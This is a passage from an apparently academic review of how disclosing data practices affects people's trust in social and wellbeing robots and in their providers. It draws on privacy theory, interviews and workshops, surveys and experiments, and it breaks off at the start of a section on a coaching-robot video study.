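New technologies also often lack settled norms. Diamantis explains in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that contextual integrity theory then calls for a comparison with an older setting that involves similar people and information. For instance, scholars have compared search engines with public libraries. A new practice that departs from the older norms is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves broader moral and political values or the purposes of the setting.

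An employee may compare a wellbeing robot to a counsellor, who keeps secrets, while the employer compares it to a company laptop, which the IT department can inspect. Critics whom Diamantis cites, including the sociologist James Rule, object that careful analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. Diamantis worries that well-funded companies would exploit this leeway in court. The leeway matters for trust even if nobody exploits it, because an employer could honestly believe it was doing nothing unusual and still shock its staff. A clear disclosure before the first session would at least reveal the disagreement.

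### Doubts about the provider's motives

Suppose a provider writes that it "may use conversations to improve its services and those of selected partners". The employee may wonder what the provider does with the conversations and why it worded this so vaguely. If the provider could easily name the partners, one obvious explanation is that it benefits from people not knowing who they are.

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this counts against the provider's benevolence, because the provider seems to put its own advantage ahead of the employee's interests. It also counts against the provider's integrity, because a statement can be true and still seem designed to mislead. Grossman's rule against lying would allow the owner of a one-ounce diamond to say that it weighs at least half an ounce. The buyer isn't harmed, because the diamond is better than the statement suggests. A provider that sells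 every transcript and says that it "may share some data" also avoids a literal falsehood, but its vague statement makes the practice sound better than it is.

Doubting a provider's motives can damage trust more than concluding that one of its practices is bad. An employee who concludes that the provider sells transcripts will think less of its data policy, but one who thinks it is being evasive may also stop believing what it says about deleting transcripts and about the manager's access to them.

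But vagueness can have innocent causes. Nissenbaum describes online advertising as so complicated that probably only a handful of experts could work out where the data goes, and guesses that most website owners who contract with advertising networks aren't among them. A small robotics company may be vague about its cloud suppliers because it doesn't fully understand their terms. That lack of understanding is a reason to doubt the company's ability, but it is hardly evidence of bad intentions.

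Vague wording is also weak evidence of bad intent if nearly all providers use it. For example, an employee might think a provider is equally likely to be well-meaning or ill-meaning, and know that nine in ten well-meaning providers and all ill-meaning ones write vague notices. After reading a vague notice, the employee should raise the chance that the provider is ill-meaning from 50% to about 53%, or 1 / (1 + 0.9). If only one in ten well-meaning providers wrote vague notices, the chance would rise to 91%. Suspicion of vague notices is therefore most justified where clear notices are common.

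### O'Neill's objection

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that more disclosure by providers need not produce more trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her Reith Lectures on BBC radio that year, she observes that "trust seemingly has receded as transparency has advanced."

O'Neill points out that people trust their friends and doctors without knowing everything about them, and thinks deception damages trust far more than secrecy does. An employer that declines to name its cloud supplier for security reasons is being secretive, but one that has its robot say "this stays between us" while a manager reads the conversation is deceiving people. Mentioning the manager's access on page nine of a long privacy policy would not excuse the deception.

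More transparency can even encourage deception, because people who know that others will read what they write may distort the truth or say as little as possible. It can also produce more information than anyone can sort through. According to O'Neill, people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and run some checks on it, and the amount of information matters much less.

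This is weak evidence about trends, because two things that happened over the same years need not be cause and effect. Elsewhere in the lectures, O'Neill doubts that people trust less than they used to, because they tell pollsters that they don't trust an institution but keep using it when they could go elsewhere. Many of O'Neill's examples also come from public services such as hospitals, schools and the police, so they may not apply to a robot's privacy notice.

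The point about checking is more persuasive, and it agrees with Grossman's condition that buyers be able to verify what sellers tell them. Nissenbaum's "transparency paradox" is another reason to doubt that better notices alone would solve the problem. A notice that covers every flow of data is too long for people to read or understand, but a short one omits details that matter, such as who the partners are and what they have promised. She argues that consent forms work tolerably well in medicine because patients already trust doctors' training, professional codes and oversight. O'Neill likewise says informed consent presupposes trust, because people need some trust to assess the information they receive. A provider that nobody trusts may therefore gain little from even a perfect disclosure.

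### The practice users assumed and the practice revealed

These arguments differ on what uninformed users assume. Someone who dislikes ambiguity leans towards the worst plausible odds, while Milgrom's sceptical buyer assumes the worst practice. Many players in Jin and colleagues' experiment were more generous in their assumptions than they should have been. An employee who thinks of the robot as a counsellor may assume that everything stays confidential, and another may never have thought about data.

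This suggests a simple rule. Disclosure raises trust when the practice it reveals is better than the user had assumed, and lowers trust when the practice is worse. With ratings like those in the example, it becomes:

change in trust = c × (r − a) − w

Here r is the user's rating of the revealed practice, and a is the rating they would give to the practice they had assumed. The factor c is how far they believe the disclosure, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The last term, w, is any worry that mentioning data at all may raise. For example, an employee who came to talk about a good memory may start thinking about servers instead, and formal privacy notices have backfired in some experiments.

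Suppose a provider announces that it keeps transcripts, and employees, who rate this practice at 50, believe the announcement completely and feel no extra worry.

| What the employee had assumed | Rating before | Rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider deletes transcripts | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| The provider keeps transcripts | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The provider sells transcripts | 10 | 50 | +40 |

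In a group with equal numbers of each kind of employee, average trust would not change, even though two thirds of the group had changed their minds considerably. An experiment that reported only the average would find no effect. The average would also barely change if most people had guessed the practice correctly or didn't believe the disclosure. So people may care a great deal about what happens to their data even when the average effect is small.

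The rule helps interpret the studies, but researchers have not established it as a law. It leaves out the trust a provider might gain by being candid, which could partly offset the trust lost over an unwelcome practice. It also treats trust as a single number, although a disclosure might improve someone's opinion of the provider's integrity while worsening their opinion of its benevolence.

A more serious problem is that the rule can explain any result after the fact, because researchers can always say that users had assumed something worse if trust rises, or something better if it falls. To test the rule, researchers would have to find out what people assume before telling them about the data practices. Asking the participants could make them think about data and spoil the comparison, so it would be better to ask a separate group of similar people. That group could also rate each possible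 practice, which would let the researchers predict before the experiment whether trust would rise or fall.

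## What people say in interviews and workshops

Whether a disclosure raises or lowers trust depends partly on what users assumed beforehand. In interviews and workshops, people can describe those assumptions in their own words and say what they would want to know. Their answers also give some idea of whether they mean the robot or the provider when they talk about trust.

### The Cambridge workshops

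Axelsson and colleagues collected the views of 22 people at three events at the University of Cambridge. Six visitors to a science festival each did a short wellbeing exercise with a robot, either a child-like QTrobot or a smaller, toy-like Misty II, and then talked to a researcher for about ten minutes. The other participants were twelve attendees of a conference for women in computer science and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. These two groups only watched a video of someone doing the exercise, and each group then discussed it for about 40 minutes.

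Everyone also filled in a worksheet on the ethics of such robots. Its six topics included data security and transparency, so people were prompted to write about data, but their answers are still informative. To protect people's privacy, the researchers made no recordings and worked from the worksheets and their own notes. Two of them did a thematic analysis, labelling passages of text and grouping the labels into broader themes. One of their four themes was "Who owns the robot and the data?"

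One festival visitor brought up the physical storage of the data, and another wanted someone to make sure the robot's memory was deleted after the session. A conference attendee wrote that only the people involved should have access to the information, and that users should know about it. Another saw a privacy risk if the provider used the data to improve its models. One academic suggested that the robot explain how it stores data at the start of a session, and added that "not enough transparency could really hinder trust."

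One festival visitor listed "putting too much trust in the robot" as a risk, because people might give away too much personal information. If clear disclosure made overly trusting people more careful, their lower trust might be better justified. The conference attendee who asked whether users can trust a robot when its data use is unclear also expected some things to be hard to explain in terms most people understand.

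### Employers and healthcare providers

When participants asked who owned the robot, they often meant who owned the data. Axelsson and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't know how robots store data or connect to other companies' software.

The academics said they would feel surveilled by a wellbeing robot if their employer had access to the data, and would not use it. They also worried that an employer might require staff to use the robot so that it could claim a "gold standard" in employee wellbeing, and that staff would then have to "perform a type of wellness." Another fear was that the robot could become a "silencing strategy," presumably because an employer could point to it instead of dealing with whatever was making people unhappy. These last two worries reflect doubt about the employer's benevolence, so a promise of confidentiality would not settle them, and telling staff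 that transcripts are deleted after 30 days would not help much.

Participants thought the case might be different if a healthcare provider owned the robot and its data. Axelsson and colleagues suggest that people trust the existing protections for healthcare more than those for wellbeing at work. Some conference attendees also pointed out that the law protects health information. Nissenbaum's theory supports the same distinction, since medical records have settled norms that wellbeing conversations at work lack. A clinic also has less obvious reason than an employer to use what it learns against the person.

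The evidence for this preference is thin. It comes mainly from a discussion among four academics, whom the researchers describe as especially critical of the robots, and nobody asked them to rate the two kinds of owner. But the worry about employers also came up in a very different study. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), 50 people sorted pipe fittings beside a robot arm that made small talk. Afterwards, one participant imagined doing the job for real and criticising the boss to a robot whose records the boss could open. "I have no idea where any of it is going," the participant said. Participants' speech went to Google's transcription service and then to an OpenAI model.

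### What people want to know before buying

For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in March and April 2024. All of them owned at least one smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers showed them a specification that combined the features of five home robots sold on Amazon. They falsely said that a company was developing the robot so that participants would think of it as a real device, and explained the deception afterwards.

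Nearly all the participants raised privacy concerns before the interviewers brought up privacy or security in the last part of the conversation. This is better evidence that people think of privacy without prompting than the Cambridge worksheets provide. The interviewers then asked what information people would want before deciding whether to buy the robot. Almost everyone expected trustworthy information about its security and data practices, but fewer people named any particular item.

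| Information wanted | How many wanted it |
|---|---|
| What the robot collects and what it can infer about them | About half |
| The purpose of the collection | About half |
| How the provider protects the data | About half |
| Privacy controls, such as limits on who can access the robot and its data | Some |
| The AI model, including its training data (after a specific question about AI) | About half |

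Participants also wanted to know who would receive the data, but Bell and colleagues don't say how many did. The figures in the table probably understate people's interest, because people in an open interview mention what comes to mind. Someone who never asks why the data is collected may still care a great deal about it.

Most participants (defined in this study as 55% to 75%) held both the manufacturer and the user responsible for privacy and security. Some looked mainly to policymakers. One participant wanted to know the company's record on data breaches, which concerns the provider's ability and perhaps its integrity. Another assumed that HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, would apply to a robot used for medical purposes. In fact, it covers a home robot only if an organisation subject to the law, such as a healthcare provider or insurer, supplies it. People in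 the United States would therefore have some legal grounds for preferring a clinic's robot to one from a shop, but some may believe that the law covers both.

Most participants wanted the information on the packaging or online, and only a few wanted the robot to provide it. But in Cambridge, people suggested that the robot explain its data storage and answer questions about its intentions. The two groups may have had different situations in mind, since a buyer can read the packaging but an employee using an office robot will never see it.

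Some participants were resigned to losing their privacy. One found it "terrifying" to think about how much Meta, Apple and Google know, but saw this as part of the social contract with such companies. People like this may keep using a product whatever they learn about it, so their continued use would be weak evidence of trust.

### Family conversations about who may know

Parents and children discussed similar questions at workshops in an Indiana museum (Levinson, McKinney and colleagues, 2024, *Our business, not the robot's*). The researchers analysed the answers of six pairs, with children aged seven to eleven. Each pair read stories about a small tabletop robot, Haru, and decided whether it was okay for Haru to do things such as tell a teacher which maths problems a child had got wrong. Parent and child answered separately first, then had to agree on a joint answer.

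In one story, a child keeps wishing for a big purple toy car. Every family refused to let the robot Haru tell a toy company to design one. Parents were also uneasy about Haru telling "someone else" a child's favourite cookie, because that could be anybody. A favourite cookie is hardly sensitive information, so they were objecting to the recipient, as Nissenbaum's theory would predict. One mother was reluctant to let a robot take and store pictures of her daughter's face. The daughter said it was okay if the robot was her "personal one." The mother took this to mean that the pictures would not go anywhere else, and agreed.

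The booklets asked each question again after explaining which sensors and functions the robot would use. The explanations made no significant difference to the families' answers, although the researchers had expected an effect on how comfortable families were. With only six families, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The explanations also mostly covered cameras, microphones and memory, with little about who would receive the data.

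In individual conversations, the explanations sometimes did matter. One mother agreed to her son's wish that Haru be allowed to know when a football needed putting away. When they learned that the robot would find this out by taking pictures of the room, both changed their answer to no. They had apparently assumed something less intrusive, so the explanation made the robot less acceptable to them. None of the stories had Haru send information to its own manufacturer, so the study can't show whether families would object to that as strongly as they did to sharing with the toy company.

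### All-or-nothing settings

Parents and children in the workshop could accept one use of data and refuse another, but real robots may not offer this choice. For *Balancing personalization and privacy*, Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and researchers who work on assistive robots for older people. They did not interview older people, so the paper reports older people's views only as the developers remembered them.

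The developers named 41 types of data collected by their robots or during development and testing. One product manager said a robot saved every conversation, along with details such as how the user had slept and what they had eaten. Several interviewees described the user's choice as "all or nothing," meaning people had to accept all the data collection or do without the robot. Another interviewee, from a private company, said people who refused weren't good candidates for the product.

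The product manager argued that anyone who lets a robot with cameras into their home probably cares less about privacy. But he also recalled that when he had the robot at home, he had a piece of plastic, made at the company, to cover its camera. He also overlooked how little choice users had. An older person who needs help may accept the robot despite serious doubts about its data use, and Mayer and colleagues would not count such acceptance as trust.

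Another interviewee, a developer, remembered a group of older people who at first insisted that no data leave the robot. After discussing the advantages, such as letting their doctor know about a health problem, they were willing to share some data if they could say "which data goes to whom." This is one account of one meeting, from someone whose company had an interest in the outcome. Still, it resembles the Cambridge preference for a healthcare provider, and it suggests that people may refuse to share any data partly because they can't choose what to share and with whom.

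Some conflicts would remain even if users had more choice. A robot that deletes everything after each session, as one of the festival visitors wanted, can't recognise the user the next time. One of the Cambridge academics thought it might be weird to have to explain yourself again to a robot that had supported you.

In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers tested a robot in family homes. They explained when it would take pictures, agreed with each family where it could go, and provided privacy switches, but some participants still found it intrusive. The researchers suggest also letting families inspect the data the robot captures, so that families could check at least part of what they had been told.

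### People who used a robot

Most of the people in these studies were imagining a product they had never owned. About half of Bell and colleagues' participants had not heard the term "social robot" before the interview, and one said she wouldn't know what to worry about until she had experienced one. In an interview, people may overlook problems that would bother them after a month with a robot, or object to things they would soon stop noticing.

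Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026, *Co-STAR*) placed a therapy robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. The robot took no video, and the system stored all its data in the home. One participant, called Ray in the paper, said he "definitely" did not trust the robot and did "not entirely" trust its developers, but he still completed five sessions. His doubts seem to have been more about talking to a machine that couldn't think than about his data. If so, a better explanation of the storage would probably not have changed his mind about the robot.

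Another participant, Julia, asked whether her name was "going to be everywhere" and stopped after three sessions. Akinrintoyo and Salomons give her privacy concerns as the reason, but elsewhere they attribute her missed sessions to a loss of interest, and her partner said that the robot's American accent had reduced her comfort and trust. If privacy was the reason, she quit over a risk that the designers had tried to prevent by storing data locally. Local storage can't reassure someone who doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it, and the researchers recommend making such protections explicit.

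In a study by Pineda and colleagues, a robot arm talked more about itself with half of the participants and mentioned made-up conversations with other people. On average, these participants revealed less about themselves than those whose robot said little about itself. One concluded that the robot would repeat their words to another worker, "so I didn't say anything afterwards." Privacy is only one of the explanations the researchers consider. People may also have found personal stories odd from an industrial arm, or thought them insincere, and the participant who went quiet also felt that the robot was trying to trick them into talking. But this participant had formed an opinion about data sharing from the robot's behavior alone, and a written promise of confidentiality might not have outweighed it.

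### When people mean the robot and when they mean the company

The most common question is who will receive the data. The Cambridge participants, the American interviewees, the families and the older people in the developer's story all raised it. It also came up in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a study of self-driving taxis. Participants worried more about leaks than about data collection, and were often unsure whether someone could watch the recordings live or only after an incident. People also often ask to know why the data is collected and to be able to delete it.

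The researchers recruited such different people that these questions probably matter in many settings. But the samples are too small and unusual to show how common any of the views are. The studies also can't show whether a good answer would raise trust, because nobody measured trust before and after giving people one. Someone in Cambridge wrote that a lack of transparency could hinder trust, a prediction that experiments with robots have since tested.

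People tend to speak of the robot when thinking about what it does in front of them, such as listening or remembering. One mother, for example, didn't want the robot Haru to "tattle" on her child. When people think about breaches, responsibility, or what someone might do with the data later, they tend to speak of a company or an employer. This roughly fits the theory that people trust the machine and its provider on different grounds.

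Participants' wording does not reliably show whether they mean the robot or its provider. The conference attendee who asked whether a user can trust "the robot" was worried about how someone would use the data, which is mostly up to the provider. One of the academics asked how users can know that the robot has their best interests at heart, and Axelsson and colleagues interpreted this as a question about trust, which may depend on who provides the robot. Of all these participants, only Ray is recorded as giving separate answers about the robot and its makers. If a questionnaire asks only whether people trust the robot, some of them may be answering about the company.

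## Surveys that measure trust in the device and trust in the provider separately

A survey needs questions about both a machine and the organisation behind it to show which of them people trust. Söllner ran such a survey at a European university to test the theory that people trust a system and its provider for different reasons. In October 2014 the university's IT centre, the provider in this case, launched a system that brought together information students had previously looked up on several websites. The old websites stayed online, so students did not have to use the new system.

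### Use and loyalty

Students in the study received a questionnaire every three weeks. In late November they rated how much they could customise the system, whether the IT centre appreciated their feedback, and how well it communicated. In mid-December they answered questions about their trust in the system and in the IT centre. Around New Year they reported how much they used the system and how loyal they were to the IT centre, such as whether they would recommend it or try its other products. Söllner analysed the answers of the 234 students who completed all three questionnaires. Spreading the questions over several weeks helps because people who answer them all in one sitting may tick high numbers throughout, which makes unrelated opinions look connected.

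The results are path coefficients, which estimate how much one score rises when another is higher and the other predictors stay the same. They are expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The coefficient from trust in the system to use was 0.36. So if two students trust the IT centre equally, but one trusts the system one standard deviation more, that student should use the system about 0.36 standard deviations more. The direction of each path comes from the theory, and the coefficient alone can't prove that one thing causes the other.

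Trust in the system predicted use but not loyalty (coefficient 0.05), while trust in the IT centre predicted loyalty (0.67) but not use (0.01). The two kinds of trust also had largely different predictors.

| What students rated in November | Path to trust in the system | Path to trust in the IT centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to customise the system | 0.45 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Appreciation of their feedback | 0.15 | 0.45 |
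| Quality of the IT centre's communication | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.36 |

Söllner expected a provider that communicates clearly to gain some trust for its system as well, but found no evidence of this. But with 234 people, such estimates are uncertain by at least 0.1 in either direction, so the study could have missed a small effect.

If the relationships were causal, multiplying the coefficients along each route gives a rough estimate that improving communication by one standard deviation would raise loyalty by about 0.25 standard deviations, almost entirely through trust in the IT centre, and use by only about 0.03. If data transparency works like other communication, a researcher who measured only how much people used a robot might conclude that transparency had no effect.

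Söllner's findings may well not apply to transparency about data use, because Söllner asked nothing about data. The paper's examples of good communication are telling users promptly about faults and keeping to announced maintenance times. A university IT centre also has no obvious reason to sell what it knows about students, so even students who had doubts about it risked little by using the system. The Cambridge academics said they would refuse to use a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data, which suggests that trust in a provider does affect use when the provider could do serious harm.

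Söllner also reports a low correlation between the two kinds of trust and takes it as evidence that students distinguished the system from its provider. They probably did, but the correlation could be low partly because the questions asked about different qualities in each, such as helpfulness in the system and integrity in the IT centre.

### Trust in a company before trying its AI

Students differ from the general public, and few people choose their university for its IT centre. *In companies we trust* (Frank, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 503 people chosen to represent Danish adults. Each person rated up to four companies they had recently used, from a list of 23 that included grocers, mobile operators and streaming services.

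The researchers distinguish trust in a technology from trust in the company that offers it, but they measured only trust in the company. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7: "I would rely on [company]", "I would trust in [company]" and "[company] is trustworthy". They also imagined that the company was about to introduce two AI services, one that would make personalised recommendations and another that would make decisions for the customer, such as renewing a subscription or ordering goods.

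Trust in the companies was fairly high, averaging 5.05 on a seven-point scale. The likelihood of starting to use the service, also on a seven-point scale, averaged only 3.78 for recommendations and 2.71 for decisions, where the AI would act on its own. People whose trust in a company was one standard deviation higher were on average 0.39 points more willing to use its AI. The difference was about 0.53 points for recommendations and 0.25 for decisions. Trust in the company alone explained about 4% of the variation in willingness.

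This seems to conflict with Söllner's finding that trust in the provider didn't predict use. But Söllner compared students who trusted the system equally, and the Danish survey couldn't make that comparison because it didn't measure trust in the technology. Its participants were also judging services that didn't exist yet, whereas the students had known their system for weeks. Frank and colleagues note that customers often have years of experience with a company and hardly any with its AI. Participants said they had used a company's AI in only 14% of cases, and in 36% they weren't sure. People may rely on a company's reputation until they know the product, and then judge the product by their experience with it. If so, an employee's opinion of the employer would matter most before the first session with the office robot. To check this, researchers would have to ask the same people about their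 trust in the company and in the product, before they try the product and again a few months later.

Customers may also trust a company in general without trusting it with their data. A customer may rely on a supermarket to deliver fresh milk but not want it to work out from the shopping that someone in the house is pregnant. Both imaginary services would have used records of the customer's past dealings with the company, but the descriptions left out who would see those records and how long the company would keep them. Frank and colleagues reasonably suggest that companies build trust through transparency and privacy protection, but their survey didn't test this.

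### A smart speaker called Amazon

If people judge a device and its maker separately, reminding them of the maker should hardly change their view of the device. Ostrowski and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this idea at MIT in *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces*. In their first study, 11 families used an Amazon Echo, a Google Home and Jibo, a small social robot that turns to face whoever is speaking. The families worked through 24 tasks, such as asking about the weather, and then ranked the three devices on statements about trust, competence, companionship and emotional engagement. They could also answer "none".

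A second study repeated this with 11 new families, but the researchers introduced each device with a short description of its company. They also changed the word that activates the Echo from "Alexa" to "Amazon". The Google Home and Jibo kept their usual names, which already included the brand.

Families rated the Echo significantly lower on trust, competence and emotional engagement when its name was Amazon. The second group of families also trusted it less than the Google Home. According to Neuroscience News' *Hey, Alexa! Are You Trustworthy?*, lead researcher Anastasia Ostrowski hadn't expected such a large difference, since the device's abilities and replies were the same. Families also rated the Echo as less "consistent and predictable" under the name Amazon. Predictability is one of Söllner's grounds for trusting a system, as opposed to its provider, so knowing about the provider seems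 to have influenced how people saw the device.

Jibo was the most trusted device in both studies, even after families had heard a description of its manufacturer. They were told little more than that the company made and sold robots. Families probably already had opinions about Amazon, but few would have had any about Jibo's maker. Cynthia Breazeal, one of the researchers, had helped develop Jibo.

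Ostrowski worries that a human name can hide the link between a device and the company that has access to the user's data. The study gives some support to this worry, but it has several weaknesses:

- The researchers didn't assign families to the two names at random. Five of the 11 families in the first study owned an Echo, compared with only three individual participants in the second, so the first group may simply have been more used to it.
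- The name and the company description changed together, and either could have caused the difference.
- Participants ranked the devices against each other. The Echo could have dropped because the description of Google made a good impression.
- The comparison of trust used 364 answers from about 60 people, and the analysis didn't allow for relatives influencing each other. This makes the result look more certain than it is.

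"Amazon" may also have done worse because it is less like a person's name. In a third study, an Echo with a screen answered to "Computer", which names no company, and families trusted it less than another Echo model that answered to "Alexa". The two models had different shapes, and the researchers had fitted the one called Alexa with a rotating flag, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the name either. A better test would use the name Alexa for every family and tell a random half of them who receives the recordings.

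### Worry about the manufacturer

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux asked directly about the manufacturer in *The Robot Privacy Paradox* (2020). In June 2016 they surveyed people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 480 responses. Participants saw pictures of social robots with people, then rated their concern about various privacy risks from 1 (none) to 5 (very high).

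| Type of concern | Examples of what participants rated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's handling of data | Protecting data poorly, selling it, sharing it with government agencies | 3.72 |
| Misuse by other people | Hacking, stalking, identity theft | 3.17 |
| Physical intrusion | Entering the bedroom, damaging belongings | 2.22 |

The researchers warn that the averages are only roughly comparable because some items describe worse events than others. Still, participants were clearly uneasy about manufacturers, but this worry had no significant effect on whether they wanted to use a robot. Their intention to use one averaged 3.15 out of 5 and was predicted by how beneficial they thought robots were and whether those around them approved. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux call this a robot privacy paradox, although they measured intentions, not behavior.

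Privacy worries may seem to have no effect because the analysis adjusts for perceived benefits. Worrying about privacy may lead a person to see less benefit in a robot, and holding benefits constant would then hide part of the worry's effect. This could have happened with the survey's measure of overall concern, whose correlation with intention was about 0.5 in magnitude before any adjustment, although only one of the measure's four items mentions privacy and the others are about feeling unsafe or at risk. Adjustment can't explain the result for manufacturers, because worry about the manufacturer explained only about 2% of the variation in intention even without it.

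A second study by the same researchers, *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* (Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2021), had a different result. Its 292 participants each read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of an invented companion robot called MIMO. In one, MIMO had a privacy certificate, complied with American and European privacy laws, stored data locally and more securely, and came with protective default settings. In the other, it had no certificate, broke those laws, had weaker security, was switched on by default and carried out extra analysis of the user's voice. MIMO's useful functions were the same in both.

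People who read about the invasive version were less willing to use MIMO, by 0.65 points on a five-point scale. This figure may be too low because the analysis held trust in the robot constant. If the invasive version reduced willingness partly by lowering trust, the 0.65 leaves out that part of the effect. The paper reports how much more worried the group that read about the invasive version was, but doesn't compare the two groups' trust.

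### Why the two robot studies disagree

The researchers attribute the difference to MIMO being a specific robot, whereas the survey asked about social robots in general. That is probably right, but the studies also made different comparisons. The survey compared worried people with less worried people, all of whom were thinking about the same robots and knew nothing about the robots' data practices. The experiment compared similar groups who had learned about different data practices.

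Someone can worry a great deal about manufacturers and still want a robot, perhaps because the people keenest on robots have also thought most about what robots record. Others may think that every company misuses data and see no point in avoiding one product, like the interviewee who regarded losing privacy to large technology companies as part of a social contract. Worry about the industry doesn't give such people a reason to reject a particular robot, but reading that the robot breaks the law and analyses the user's voice does.

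So general worry about data is a poor predictor of how people will react to specific information, and the survey is therefore weak evidence that users don't care about data practices. The experiment can't show which practice mattered, because the invasive version combined intrusive data collection with poor security and lawbreaking. A reader might have rejected MIMO because it seemed badly made. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux also point out that their descriptions made privacy quite prominent, and that real buyers are unlikely to find the same information presented so concisely.

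Everyone in the experiment learned something about MIMO's data practices. Without a group that learned nothing, we can't tell whether the protective version attracted people or the invasive version put them off. The earlier survey offers a rough substitute, since its participants knew nothing about any robot's practices and both studies used the same measures of concern. Average concern about the manufacturer was 3.14 for the protective MIMO, 4.22 for the invasive one and 3.72 for robots in general. The samples are two and a half years apart, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that uninformed people assume practices about halfway between the two versions. If so, they would be reassured to learn that a robot protects their data and alarmed to learn that it doesn't, as the simple rule about assumed and revealed practices predicts.

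People's intentions don't always match their behavior. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux cite a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which privacy concerns affected intentions to use online services about as much as actual use. The exception was data sharing, where concerns affected intentions more strongly than behavior. MIMO's effect on willingness to buy a robot may therefore be more realistic than any prediction about what people would tell the robot at home.

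### Questions about companies, put to robots

Many robot studies borrow their trust questions from research on online shopping and replace the company with a robot. Their results are hard to interpret because the original questions are about what an organisation does with data.

*Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information*, by Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues, reports a study of 113 visitors to a science festival in Barcelona, who spent about five minutes answering questions on a robot's touch screen. Privacy warnings, shown in some cases, made no significant difference to how much the visitors answered overall. The visitors then rated five statements about what the researchers call "trusting beliefs". The paper credits these statements to Malhotra and colleagues, who wrote them in 2004 about online companies, but in Barcelona every statement was about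 "the robot". The table gives two ways a visitor could have understood each statement.

| The statement, in short | Taken as a question about the robot | Taken as a question about the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is trustworthy in handling information | Does it record answers correctly? | Does the provider keep them secure? |
| It tells the truth and keeps promises about the information | Is what it says on the screen correct? | Does the provider do what the screen says? |
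| It keeps the user's best interests in mind | Does it use the answers to make good suggestions? | Does the provider put users before profit? |
| It is predictable and consistent in using the information | Does it react the same way each time? | Does the provider stick to its policy? |
| It is honest about using the information | Does it show what it is recording? | Does the provider admit to every use? |

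The average ratings were between 5.0 and 5.4 out of 7, which suggests some trust, but visitors also agreed slightly, with an average of 4.5, that giving the robot personal information would be risky. These answers are compatible if visitors liked the robot but had doubts about where their information would go. It is also unclear how visitors could judge after five minutes whether the robot used information consistently.

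The correlations suggest that many visitors were rating the robot itself. Trusting beliefs correlated at 0.63 with how useful people found the robot and 0.61 with how easy it was to use, but only 0.05 with how risky they thought it was to give it information. Aryania and colleagues had expected trust to reduce perceived risk, as earlier research had found for online companies. The lack of that effect here makes sense if the statements no longer measured trust in a company.

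The 2020 survey by Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux has the same fault and a similar pattern of results. One of its hypotheses concerns trust in robot manufacturers, but participants rated statements about robots, such as "Robots are truthful in their dealings with me." Their answers had a correlation of about 0.7 with the benefits they expected from robots and essentially none with their worry about manufacturers. If the statements had measured trust in manufacturers, people who worried that manufacturers would sell their data should have scored lower. The MIMO questionnaire even asked whether "such a robot is a capable and proficient service provider".

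Another possible explanation for these correlations is that some people agree with any positive statement, which would make ratings of trust, usefulness and ease of use rise together. Even then, researchers could not tell whom the respondents trusted.

Asking separate questions about the company helps only if they measure trust in it. Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer (2022), in *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention*, showed 341 people a video of the robot Pepper in a service job. They measured the robot's trustworthiness and safety, the company's responsibility for what the robot does, and the threat to privacy as separate factors. The robot's humanlike social behavior and its trustworthiness and safety had the most influence on whether people would use it. However, the study can't compare trust in the robot with trust in the company, because people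 can hold a company responsible for a robot without trusting the company.

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question twice, once about the robot and once about a named provider. For the office robot, employees could rate whether the robot, its developer and their employer would each keep their best interests in mind when handling what they had said. They should also be able to answer that they don't know who the developer is. Because the wording would be identical, the ratings couldn't differ because the questions asked about different qualities, as they could in Söllner's study. Employees should rate the robot before the questionnaire mentions anyone else, since a company's name might affect how people rate a device, as it may have done with the Echo.

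## Experiments in which a robot explains its data use

One participant in the Cambridge workshops predicted that a lack of transparency could hinder trust in a robot. Researchers can test this by having a robot explain its data use to some people but not to others, and comparing how much each group trusts it. Most of the differences they have found are small. Letting people decide what happens to their data seems to raise trust more than explaining how it is used.

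### A robot and a kiosk that record faces

A machine that recognises people must first enrol them by recording their faces. In *Be More Transparent and Users Will Like You*, Vitale, Tonkin and colleagues (2018) put an enrolment system on a humanoid robot that spoke and gestured, and an equivalent one on a kiosk with a screen. Each system had two versions, only one of which told users how it processed and stored their data.

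Users had a significantly better experience with the version that gave this information, on both the robot and the kiosk. But the information did not significantly affect their privacy considerations, including how much private information they gave the machine. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *What did you hear and what did you see?* that users found the transparent robot more predictable, attractive and novel. Predictability is one of Söllner's grounds for trusting a system, so the information may have improved something close to trust. However, finding a robot predictable is very different from trusting its provider to protect a recording of one's face.

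The kiosk raised significantly more privacy concern than the robot when both gave the same information. In an earlier analysis, the same team had found that the robot obtained more private information than the kiosk, but the difference was significant only when both explained their data use, although the explanation had no significant effect on either machine alone. Perhaps it made people slightly more open with the robot and slightly more guarded with the kiosk, with each change too small to detect by itself.

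The two machines handled data the same way, so users had no more reason to worry about one than the other. The robot's voice and gestures may have made the same policy sound more reassuring. That would help a provider that wants people to enrol, but it wouldn't give users a better reason for their trust.

### Four videos of a coaching robot

Nilgar and colleagues varied user control as well as transparency. They recruited 200 people online, mostly from the UK and the US, to watch four two-minute videos of a robot that assisted a human wellbeing coach. The robot was an animated figure on a screen. Participants saw each scene over the client's shoulder and imagined being the client, who had already agreed to give the robot access to an activity tracker.

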